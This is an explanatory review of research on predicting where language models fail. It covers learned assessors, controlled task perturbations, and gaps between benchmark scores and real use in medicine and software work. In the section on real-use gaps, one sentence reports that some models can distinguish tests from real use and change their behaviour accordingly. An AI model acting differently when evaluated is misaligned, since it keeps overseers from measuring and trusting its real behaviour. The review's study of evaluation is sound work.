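Pacchiardi and colleagues also looked at the assessor's worst forecasts for a 2024 version of GPT-4o. The questions that the assessor wrongly predicted GPT-4o would get right were short, and many looked straightforward. Those it wrongly predicted GPT-4o would fail were very long, and many were about law or engineering. One was about the owner of a Detroit drug store who carried his takings to a bank in Canada without reporting them. The assessor gave GPT-4o a 35% chance of answering correctly, and it did. Pacchiardi and colleagues attribute such misses to GPT-4o, since the forecasts seem reasonable. Another possible explanation is that the assessor relied on length and subject, which are only loosely related to what makes a question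 hard for GPT-4o.

These simple assessors were meant as a baseline for others to beat. They used only the question's text, although the rules also allow assessors to use a model's internal activity as it processes the question. People aren't obviously better at such predictions. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite an online forecasting game by the researcher Nicholas Carlini, in which players predicted GPT-4's successes only slightly better than chance.

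Shang, Tang and He (2026), in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, got better results in August 2026 by combining the question's text with item response theory. In their model,

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a_m + u_m\cdot\phi(e_x)$$

Here $e_x$ is a numerical representation of the question's text, and $\phi$ converts it into a short list of the question's characteristics. The list $u_m$ describes how model $m$ responds to each characteristic, and $a_m$ reflects its general success rate on the task. Because the characteristics come from the text, the formula can forecast results even for a question that no model has answered.

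Shang and colleagues applied this to 11 of HELM's scenarios, training on 80% of the questions in a scenario and testing on the rest. They calculated AUROC for each question, checking whether the models that got it right had higher forecasts than those that got it wrong, and for each model, checking whether the questions it got right had higher forecasts than those it got wrong. Only the AUROC for each model measures how well the forecasts identify the questions that model gets wrong.

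Both figures were high within a scenario. But Shang and colleagues report the 90th percentile, so about nine in ten models did no better than the figure given for ranking a model's questions. This choice makes the method look better than it would for a typical model, and may explain some of the difference from PredictaBoard's results.

### Tasks with no earlier results

Shang and colleagues then trained on one scenario and made forecasts for another. For several pairs of scenarios, the forecasts still ranked models fairly well on a given question. But when they ranked questions for a given model, the AUROC was much closer to 0.5. This result is more discouraging because the reported AUROC is the 90th percentile across models, so the typical model's figure can't be higher and is probably lower.

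The difference makes sense because a forecaster can use the general factor in benchmark scores to rank models on an unfamiliar task without knowing anything about the task, but ranking the questions requires knowing what makes them hard, which can change from task to task. Shang and colleagues conclude that their method can't replace direct testing on representative data.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also took the assessors trained on MMLU-Pro and tested them on a new task, 5,761 questions from BIG-bench Hard, using the 38 models with results on both. The forecasts were worse than on MMLU-Pro, especially in calibration. Similarly, in earlier work that they cite, language models that had learned to predict their own success did satisfactorily overall but struggled with new tasks.

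Calibration is particularly likely to suffer on a new task because the assessor doesn't know how hard the task is overall. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), accuracy ranged from 50% to 82% across six datasets kept out of training. An assessor whose forecasts averaged 82% would be right on average for the easiest dataset but 32 points too high on the hardest.

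In the same work, however, a trained confidence score had an AUROC of 0.78 on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions that the model answered correctly 73% of the time, compared with 0.59 for the model's own rating of its answers. So some of what a predictor learns about failures can carry over to a new dataset. But all six datasets are question-answering tests, and such a score might do worse on very different kinds of task.

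Training a predictor on several models' answers might also help it work on new models and tasks. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) describes a single predictor that learns from the past answers of many models. The paper tests it on models left out of training, and also trains it on MMLU and tests it on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The predictor generally outperformed those trained on just one model's answers. The gain may come from learning which questions are hard for models in general, which would help less in predicting failures peculiar to one model.

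Forecasters can also work without question-level results. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), a language model reads a description of a task, with some details removed, and estimates another model's score from 0 to 100. It might start at 20%, the expected score from guessing on a test with five answer options, then raise its estimate because the prompt includes worked examples and lower it because the subject is unfamiliar. This fully counts as prediction for a new task, but even a perfect forecast would give only an average score, and the user would still not know which answers to check.

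The table compares the accuracy of these forecasts and the information they used. It gives errors in points for forecasts of average scores and AUROC for forecasts on single questions.

| Study | Case | What the predictor had already seen | Error or AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krumdick and colleagues | New model | 55 other models' answers to every question in the forecast tasks, and 16 of the new model's answers on other tasks | Under 7 points |
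| Zhang and colleagues | New model of similar strength | Other models' answers to the whole benchmark, and 50 of the new model's | Best learned method 2.7 points, AIPW 3.3, simple average 4.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Stronger new model | The same, but only from the weakest half of models | Same learned method 12.8 points, AIPW 4.0, simple average 4.6 |
| Bowyer and colleagues | New model of similar strength | 30 other models' answers to the whole benchmark, and the new model's answers to a tenth of it | Their own method 1.5 points, AIPW 2.4, simple average 2.8 |
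| Bowyer and colleagues | Stronger new model | The same, but only from the weakest half of models | Their own method 10.5 points, AIPW 2.9, simple average 3.1 |
| Pacchiardi and colleagues | New question | The same model's results on other MMLU-Pro questions | AUROC mostly near 0.5, about 0.7 at best |
| Shang and colleagues | New question | Many models' results on other questions from the same scenario | High AUROC for ranking a model's questions (90th percentile) |
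| Pacchiardi and colleagues | New task | The same model's results on MMLU-Pro, but none on BIG-bench Hard | Worse than on MMLU-Pro, especially in calibration |
| Shang and colleagues | New task | Many models' results on one other scenario | AUROC much closer to 0.5 for ranking a model's questions (90th percentile) |
| *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* | New task | Results on other datasets | AUROC 0.78 on BioASQ |

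## Experiments that change one feature of a task to find the cause of failure

The assessor that wrongly predicted GPT-4o would fail long questions about law was trained on records of past answers, in which question length and subject were often correlated. A researcher can separate their effects by changing only the length of each question and giving the model both versions.

Suppose a model answers $n$ questions in both versions. If it gets $b$ of them right only in the original form and $c$ right only in the altered form, its score falls by

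$$\frac{b-c}{n}$$

With 200 questions, $b = 30$ and $c = 10$, the drop is 10 points. The subject and the format are the same in both versions, so they can't explain the drop. The model answered 10 questions correctly only in the changed version, which suggests that some answers vary by chance, so careful experimenters ask each version several times.

A list of failed BIG-bench tasks doesn't show what caused the failures, since any two tasks differ in many ways. *MemoReason* (2026) makes this criticism of earlier studies of whether models rely on remembered facts. Some compared scores on a dataset about fictitious things with scores on a different dataset about real ones. A lower score on the fictitious set could be due to the unfamiliar names or to that set being harder. *MemoReason* keeps the task the same and changes only how familiar the named things are.

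### HELM's altered inputs and contrast sets

HELM includes simple experiments of this kind, in which Liang and colleagues rerun questions with mild changes that should not affect the answer, such as common misspellings and different capitalisation. They then score the model on its worst result across the versions of each question. Models that were accurate on the original questions also tended to do well on this stricter measure, but there were exceptions. On NarrativeQA, a reading-comprehension test, Microsoft and NVIDIA's TNLG v2 had the third-best score on the original questions, 72.6%, but scored only 38.9% on the stricter measure.

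This model's 34-point drop can't be attributed to typing errors alone, because a worst-case score also falls when a model answers inconsistently. If a model had an independent 80% chance of answering each of four versions correctly, regardless of spelling, its average score would be 80% and its worst-case score 41%.

*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) uses a similarly strict score, which counts a success only if the model follows all ten closely related versions of an instruction. On word-count instructions, GPT-5 fell from 96.0% to 88.0% and Qwen3-32B from 83.1% to 40.0%. If GPT-5 had an independent 96% chance on each version, it would pass all ten only 66% of the time, so its failures were apparently concentrated in a small share of the instructions. Both models are therefore still sensitive to small changes, though GPT-5, the stronger model,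 is much less so.

Contrast sets use small edits that reverse the right answer, to test whether a model wrongly keeps its original answer. HELM uses them for the IMDB film reviews and for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. A model that answers "yes" to every BoolQ question is stable under misspelling, but it will get one version of every contrasting pair wrong. Liang and colleagues used contrast sets for only these two scenarios because few datasets have them, and there is no general procedure for making such edits and working out the new answers.

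These tests can show that a model is sensitive to spelling or ignores a decisive word. They reveal little about other causes of failure, such as the number of steps in a problem, because Liang and colleagues chose changes that resemble ordinary typing and did not change the problems themselves.

### How probable the answer is

In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) began with a theory of why models fail, based on the fact that developers train them mainly to predict the next word of Internet text. An earlier version, *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), derives predictions from this theory before testing them. Models should do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even on tasks where probability is irrelevant. The probability of the input should also matter, but less. Models should do better on common tasks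 than on rare variants of them.

One test used shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "hello" becomes "uryyb". The decoding steps are the same for every message, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and only 13% when it was improbable. The finding comes close to a full explanation of the failure, because it links a property of the model (a bias towards probable text) to a property of the task (the probability of the answer), and the researchers had predicted it.

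Reasoning models, which are newer than GPT-4, work through a problem at length before answering and get extra training for tasks like these. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Accuracy still depended on how probable the answer was. On shift ciphers, it ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

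The gap between common and rare tasks mostly closed with o1-preview. The model scored 100% at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% at forming them from the second letters, although it generated far more text when using the second letters. But the gap returned when McCoy and colleagues made the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", the model was substantially better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. A model can therefore do well on an easy test and still have a weakness that affects its performance on harder tasks.

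Later evidence is weaker. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 decoded a shift cipher, though it often wrote that its answer might be wrong because the output did not make sense in English. It failed in all five attempts to encode a text with a shift of 3, although it could produce correct intermediate steps. An encoded message is an improbable string of letters, so the failure fits the theory, but the test consisted of only five attempts at one text.

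Some cipher failures may have a narrower cause. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) reports that GPT-4o often misplaces "s" and "t" in the alphabet when the shift is 10. Correcting those positions should remove these errors, even when the message is improbable. Today's best models are far better than any of these models and may well decode such messages without error.

### New names and numbers in school mathematics

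GSM-Symbolic, by Mirzadeh and colleagues, turns GSM8K's word problems into templates, partly to check whether models had memorised the published questions. In one template, someone peels food at a given rate and sautés it in batches, and the model must work out the total time. If Sophia peels 6 shrimps a minute and sautés 30 in 10 minutes, 90 shrimps take 90/6 + (90/30) × 10 = 45 minutes. If Claire peels 5 onions a minute and sautés 20 in 7 minutes, the same method gives 100/5 + (100/20) × 7 = 55 minutes for 100 onions.

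Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models on 50 variants of each of 100 questions. The models consistently did worse on the variants, and the researchers took this as evidence of limited logical reasoning. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the models using statistics that account for some question templates being harder than others. Only eight models showed a significant change. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, and when the analysis accounted for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight.

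To look for causes, Długosz and colleagues then changed the prompt. Some versions asked the model to list the given quantities before solving the problem, and others asked for Python code, so that a computer did the arithmetic.

| Model | What happened to the drop | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| gemma-2b | Survived simple rewording, but vanished when the model listed the quantities first | Losing track of which number belongs to what |
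| phi-2 | Survived rewording, but vanished when the model wrote code | Arithmetic with larger numbers |
| gemma-2-9b and Mathstral | Appeared only with the original prompt | Reliance on patterns learned in training |
| Llama 3 8B | Appeared only with the original prompt, but some new prompts led to many empty answers | Trouble following an unfamiliar format while solving the problem |

Długosz and colleagues present these causes as hypotheses, which researchers would need to check by studying the models' internal workings. Even so, the hypotheses are much more informative than the original result, because two models could lose the same number of points on the variants and need completely different remedies.

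Most models showed no significant drop, but a test of one model could easily miss a real drop of 3 points. For a model that solves 80% of problems, the score on 100 original questions has a standard error of about 4 points.

A larger replication did find a drop of about that size. Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, corrected the templates, translated them into 15 languages and tested newer open models, including Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3. Across 705 combinations of model and language, accuracy was 3.14 points lower on the variants. In English the drop was only 1.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.6 to 4.0, so it may be zero. In Russian it was 5.5 points. The effect has persisted on average, but it is too small to support sweeping claims about reasoning, and larger numbers in the variants may still explain part of it.

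Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, object that random variants make models look more robust than they are. They searched for the names and numbers that would make each template hardest for a given model, which produced performance drops up to five times larger than random variants did. They tested somewhat older models, such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Their search also doesn't show how often users would encounter these worst cases.

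For one of the Llama models, Mondorf and colleagues also tested which measures could separate failures from successes. Measures computed from the problem's text alone had an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.54, close to guessing. The best measure compared the model's internal activity while answering with its activity during earlier correct answers to the same template, and had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.80. This measure can flag a suspect answer only after the model has produced it.

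Translating a task changes its language but leaves the underlying problem the same. Enevoldsen and colleagues forecast models' scores in a language they had left out, using the model's size, whether it reasons before answering, how much text in the language is available online and how far the language's grammar differs from English. The forecasts for individual models were off by about 6 points. Language features explained 92% of the differences in average difficulty between languages, but only 23% of the differences in which models struggled with which languages. One model, Apertus-70B, scored 23% in English, compared with the 75% predicted from its size and the language. So even when researchers know why a language is hard for models in general, they may not foresee a particular model's failure.

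They also checked where in the solution the errors arose. In languages with less online text, models were worse at picking out the right numbers, at the intermediate calculations and, most of all, at the final answer. Poor reading of the question therefore can't be the whole explanation.

### Adding an irrelevant passage

Mirzadeh and colleagues also made variants with irrelevant clauses. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, ran this type of experiment with harder problems, using 60 from graduate-level microeconomics. Each has a version with an added passage that looks relevant but leaves the solution unchanged. The passage is typically 37 words, in a problem of about 226. Akimitsu gave each version to 38 models, five times with a request for an explanation and five times without, and scored 45,402 answers.

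The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 points on average, and 37 of the 38 models did worse. The most affected model lost 27.3 points, while Claude Sonnet 4 was essentially unchanged, gaining 0.2. Models that reason by default were more accurate overall, but they lost 11.4 points, compared with 13.9 for models with no reasoning mode. That difference could easily be due to chance.

Akimitsu also had another model grade the written explanations. The share with correct reasoning fell from 57.9% to 45.9%, but the share in which the final answer followed from the reasoning hardly changed (85.9% and 84.6%). The passage therefore seems to cause errors in the models' reasoning, and the models then give answers that follow from that reasoning. Checking only whether an explanation is consistent won't reveal these errors.

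Accuracy fell most, by 17.6 points, on problems that the models had rated as easy, compared with 6.1 points on those they had rated hardest. Part of this difference arises because the models had never solved 42.3% of the hardest-rated problems even without the passage, so their scores on those could not fall.

This is the best recent evidence that a single change can make many models fail, including reasoning models. But Akimitsu did not include a third version with neutral text of the same length, so it isn't clear how much of the drop comes from the misleading content and how much from the extra length. Akimitsu keeps the problems private to prevent leaks, though other researchers can ask for them. Until some do, few people can judge whether the added passages ever make a problem ambiguous.

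### Human difficulty as a guide to models' errors

In *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues found that models did better on questions that people find easier. But even the larger and more heavily trained models made errors on easy questions. There was no level of difficulty at which users could rely on them, so someone who can't test a model can't safely assume it will get easy questions right. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, a researcher quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, notes that these models tended to give plausible wrong answers when they could have avoided the question.

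This is weaker evidence about causes than the altered problems provide, because easy and hard questions differ in many ways besides difficulty. Faulty answer keys probably don't explain all the errors on easy questions, at least for the models of early 2025. After Vendrow and colleagues cleaned their benchmarks, almost every model still made mistakes on almost every benchmark.

Zhou and colleagues later posted dozens of similar failures by o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models, but describe them as anecdotal. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested models more systematically, using Dutch word puzzles. GPT-4.1 solved 78.9% of the puzzles for which all three human judgments were correct and 31.4% of those for which all three were wrong. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles in the second group. Puzzles that are hard for people still tend to be harder for models, but human difficulty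 is a poor guide to what a strong model can't solve.

*Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more than 80% of people spotted the words "loll" and "illicit" in puzzles where models missed them 98.3% of the time. Both words have doubled consonants, which may be why the models missed them. To test this, someone would need to compare how often models miss words with and without doubled consonants, using words that are equally common and equally long.

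Some failures on easy tasks have disappeared. Language models were once well known for miscounting the letters in a word. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) put five letter-counting questions to six models, 100 times each, with reasoning switched off and then set to high. Accuracy rose from 80.3% to 99.3%. The two Claude models were right every time in both settings.

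### Explaining a concept and using it

Someone who can define a haiku can usually recognise one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that examiners rely on regularities like this, and that these may not hold for models.

They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function $f$ that labels every relevant example as valid or invalid, and write $f^*$ for the correct one. A keystone $S$ is a minimal set of questions that a person can answer correctly only by having the correct interpretation. A model has "potemkin understanding" if

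$$f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{for all } x \in S,\quad \text{but}\quad f \neq f^*$$

The model passes the test that would show understanding in a person, but still gets other uses of the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a score on exam questions predicts the score on similar questions, but doubt that it predicts performance on other work.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports tests of seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. In those cases, they still failed 40% of the time on each of two further tasks, producing an example of the concept and editing one. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme and then wrote lines that didn't rhyme. When classifying examples, the models were wrong about 27.5% of the time, which the paper reports as 0.55 because it uses a scale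 where guessing scores 1.

One objection is that people, like models, find it easier to define a concept than to use it. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of mistakes that they think no one who understood the concept would make, but this reply is weak because they could have given people the same test. They have stronger evidence from asking models to judge their own examples. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and OpenAI's o3-mini only about 1.5% of the time, so this kind of inconsistency was already rare in one model from early 2025.

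*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) offers another reading of the results, in which a model's ability to explain a concept is real but poorly connected to its ability to use it. On either reading, a good explanation isn't enough evidence that a model can do the task.

Newer tests of similar design give mixed results. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares how well models state what a character in a story knows with how well they use this to predict or judge the character's behaviour. On one benchmark, a Llama model scored 99.4% on stating what the character knows and 27.5% on applying it. On another, the gaps ranged from 8.5 points to slightly below zero, and on a third, a Qwen model did better at application. The size of the gap depends on the test as well as the model. Interventions could recover part of the lost accuracy.

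*Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) studies strategies in a market where firms compete by location. GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy in roughly 30% of cases but almost never carried one out. Under one condition, GPT-5-mini described a correct strategy and carried one out equally often, each in 25.9% of cases, and the paper concludes that the gap between the two had closed. But its results also list a gap rate of 14.8% for this condition. Apparently the model sometimes described the right strategy without following it, and about as often followed it without describing it, so the overall rates matched.

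### Badly posed questions, lost answers and causes that do not carry over

An experimenter who changes a question can accidentally introduce a fault. Enevoldsen and colleagues found a template that asks how much more likely someone is to roll a number above 3 on a die than to roll two even numbers in a row. The probabilities are 1/2 and 1/4, so both "twice as likely" and "25 percentage points" are reasonable answers. They found such faults by having Claude Opus 4.8 attempt 20 versions of each problem and reading every template on which it made mistakes. This method works only while the checking model is much better than the models under test.

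Sometimes a model appears to fail at a task because it never gave an answer. In the same project, EuroLLM-1.7B exceeded its output limit in 54% of cases, and the smallest Qwen 3.5 model, with reasoning switched on, returned almost nothing in 95%. Enevoldsen and colleagues excluded both models. Counting the missing answers as wrong would have made them look very bad at arithmetic. Akimitsu likewise excluded 133 answers that were cut short.

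Models put their answer in the required box 94.5% of the time in German but only 77.1% in Marathi. Enevoldsen and colleagues mark unreadable answers wrong because they consider reporting the answer as asked part of the task. That is reasonable for a user whose software has to read the box, but it means that some of the gap between the languages comes from failure to follow the format. A more forgiving grader might remove that part of the gap without any change to the model.

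The most serious limitation is that a cause found in one model may not apply to the next. Długosz and colleagues found several likely causes among just eight models, and letter counting went from a standard example of failure to a task that some models do perfectly. Researchers also have to think of a feature before they can change it. Some instead rate what existing questions demand, but then features that tend to occur together remain hard to separate. An old experiment is still useful as a plan for testing a new model, and repeating it can take little compute. Enevoldsen and colleagues' test runs took 180 hours of GPU time in total.

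## Comparisons of benchmark scores with results in real use

When people start using a model at home or at work, the tasks, the way they describe them and the standard for a good result can all change at once, unlike in a controlled experiment. Most buyers care about how a model performs in this kind of new setting.

More than a hundred experts wrote the International AI Safety Report 2026, with support from over 30 countries and international organisations. According to the OECD's summary, they found that current evaluation techniques often fail to predict real-world performance. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* says more mildly that evaluations before release do not always predict behaviour in use.

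A gap between benchmark scores and results in real use can have several causes, which call for different remedies. The real tasks may differ from the tested ones, the result may depend on how a person uses the model's output, or the people who receive the work may judge it by a stricter standard than the test's. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that some models can also distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

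### Medical decisions with a chatbot

*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes the clearest evidence on human interaction with chatbots, a randomised trial with 1,298 people in Britain. Doctors wrote scenarios, such as a young man who gets a severe headache after a night out. Participants had to work out what might be wrong and what to do, such as see a GP or go to hospital. Some used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Command R+ or Llama 3. The others used whatever they liked, and most chose a search engine.

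Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that when researchers gave the medical scenarios directly to the models, the models identified the condition 95% of the time and the right action just over 56% of the time. People using the same models identified the condition less than 35% of the time and the right action about 44% of the time. People who used search engines identified the condition more than 40% of the time, a statistically significant difference from the chatbot users.

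The test scores were misleading about which task the models would help with more, as well as about the size of the failure. When people used the models, they got more help in choosing an action than in naming a condition, whereas the scores had suggested that the models would be much more helpful in naming a condition.

Bean and colleagues found that people often didn't know what to tell the model, that the models gave very different answers to slightly different descriptions, and that the models often mixed good advice with bad, which people struggled to tell apart. Some participants ignored a correct diagnosis.

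Two participants described the same kind of hemorrhagic stroke to GPT-4o, both mentioning a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o correctly advised seeking immediate help. The other had a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a migraine and rest in a dark room. The second participant had left out the most important fact, the sudden onset, which is a classic sign of this kind of stroke, and GPT-4o gave its advice without it. Written exam questions normally include every fact the answer depends on, so they can't test for this kind of failure.

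Nature Asia (2026) reports that simulated conversations, with a program playing the patient, also failed to predict the problems that arose with real users, though they are much cheaper than recruiting people.

The participants were acting out scenarios, and the models date from 2024. Newer models may be better at asking for missing facts, so the gap could be smaller today. But better medical knowledge alone would not have closed it, since the models' knowledge was already close to the top of the scale.

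The gap also depends on who is using the model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 34 medical students with access to a language model chose the right diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for 34 students without one. In one case, a rare blood vessel disease, the figures were 85.3% and 0%. Medical students probably know better than the public which symptoms matter and which suggestions to believe, though the two trials also used different cases.

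### Which tasks people trust a model with

A benchmark puts the same questions to every model, but users choose what to ask, partly based on what they have seen a model do. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples of how people use a model's right and wrong answers to predict how it will do on other questions, across 79 tasks from MMLU and BIG-bench.

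Vafa and colleagues found that people generalised in consistent ways from a model's answers to how it would do on other questions, and that a program could learn to predict these generalisations. But people's expectations did not match where the models succeeded. As a result, more capable models, such as GPT-4, can do worse than weaker ones on the questions people choose to give them, especially when mistakes have serious consequences.

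An invented example shows how a stronger model can serve a user worse than a weaker one. Suppose the user gains 1 point from each right answer and loses 9 from each wrong one, so a model is worth using only if it is right more than 90% of the time. A strong model would get 850 of 1,000 questions right, and a weak one 600. Having seen the strong model solve some hard problems, the user trusts it with 500 questions that look easy, and it gets 440 (88%) right. The user trusts the weak model with only 100 questions, and it gets 97 right. The user loses 100 points overall with the strong model and gains 70 with the weak one.

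| Model | Score on all 1,000 questions | Result if a mistake costs 1 point | Result if a mistake costs 9 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 85% | 440 − 60 = 380 | 440 − 540 = −100 |
| Weak | 60% | 97 − 3 = 94 | 97 − 27 = 70 |

The weak model does less harm because its limits are obvious. So in Burden's formula for an expected score, $p(q)$, the probability that a question comes up, differs for each model. Even a benchmark of realistic questions can then rank two models in the wrong order for a particular user.

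GPT-4 is an old model, and Vafa and colleagues studied benchmark questions, not people's own work. It is hard to guess whether the effect is larger or smaller with today's models, because they make fewer mistakes but people may also trust them with more. A later trial with software developers provides evidence that people misjudge these tools even after using them for real work.

### Developers working on their own projects

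METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran this trial in the first half of 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, had 16 experienced developers list real tasks from open-source projects that they had worked on for five years on average. For each of 246 tasks, a random draw decided whether the developer could use AI tools. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The effect of AI is

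$$S=\frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time without AI}}-1$$

so a negative value means that AI saves time. The developers forecast −24%, and after finishing they believed the effect had been −20%. It was actually +19%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted −39% and −38%.

At that time the best models could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own, as METR (2026) noted in a later study of code review. The two results are compatible, because the benchmark doesn't measure the developer's time. Suppose a task takes two hours by hand and a model solves half of such tasks. If the developer spends an hour writing prompts, waiting and checking the code, and has to start over by hand after a failed attempt, the average time with AI is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 hours, the same as without it. If the prompting, waiting and checking take 80 minutes,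 the task takes 17% longer with the model on average.

The effect of AI on programmers' speed also depends on the kind of task. Two earlier experiments found that AI made programmers 56% and 21% faster, but on artificial tasks. In the first, programmers wrote a very basic web server that had to pass tests they could see. METR's trial, which found a slowdown, used projects that averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had high standards for contributions. Becker and colleagues, who ran the trial, examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. They warn that the result may not apply to other settings or later models.

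A follow-up with newer tools began in August 2025. METR (2026) estimates that ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, and both intervals include zero.

The true saving is probably larger, because the developers who benefited most from AI were the least willing to work without it. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but considers the data very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

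Faster developers don't necessarily make a faster team. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites records from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. The individual gains had persisted by May 2026, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had grown several times faster than those gains. The data are observational, so other changes in the teams may have contributed.

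### Code that passes the tests but not the review

In a real open-source project, code that passes SWE-bench Verified's hidden tests would still need approval from a maintainer, one of the people who decide what goes into the project. METR had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects review 296 changes that five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written for 95 problems. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

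Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, the adjusted rates were 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores. Maintainers would not have merged about half of the changes that passed the tests.

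Some of these changes fell short only by stricter standards, because they were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or did not fix the reported problem, which are errors that the tests missed and any user would object to.

The maintainers' reasons also show progress that a single pass rate would not. Claude Opus 4 had hardly more changes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but its changes were more often rejected for poor code quality, which is much less serious than failing the tests.

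METR warns against reading the result as a limit on what models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review, and better prompting might solve many of the quality problems. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject everything that failed the tests. OpenAI's audit found that some of the tests reject correct fixes, so this assumption would make the gap look too large, but METR found only one such case in the 27 problems it checked.

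Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, has tried to build maintainers' standards into a benchmark. According to *Introducing FrontierCode*, over 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain and spent more than 40 hours on each task. Their criteria cover correctness, the quality of the model's own tests, style, and whether the change stays within the task's scope. *FrontierCode 2.0* introduced a harder version in October 2026. A solution that fails any "blocking" criterion scores zero.

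Many of FrontierCode's criteria concern things that the task instructions don't mention. The instructions might describe a bug in one part of a program when the same bug exists in a parallel part, and a good solution has to fix both. A typical coding benchmark specifies nearly everything. In one Terminal-Bench 4.0 task, for example, the model has to write a faster version of a graph library, and the instructions list the features to leave out and the required speed-up (5,000 times).

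| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

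Scores on the older version predict the order of the models on the newer one quite well, since 24 of the 28 pairs of models stay in the same order. They predict poorly how much each model's score falls. SWE-2 was 3.3 points behind GPT-6 Astra on the older version and is 18.9 points behind on the newer one, dropping from third place to sixth.

Stricter standards can't account for the whole drop. The new version of FrontierCode has 43% more blocking criteria, but it also draws on 55% more projects, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code. FrontierCode is still a benchmark, and its standard may be higher than what projects apply in practice. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition uses a reference solution that differs from the code the project accepted. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an outside review of the previous version, gives the verdict "Not enough info".

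### Whole pieces of work

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, by the standards it applies to employees. The test covered six models and 11 tasks, which ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*), yet a manager would have rejected or revised every result.

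Arithmetic partly explains this. If each job has 20 requirements and a model always misses one, it meets 95% of the requirements but completes no jobs. A 65% score also doesn't mean that the models can handle 65% of the difficulty, because they may have met the easier criteria. Hong and colleagues found them better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that requires judgement.

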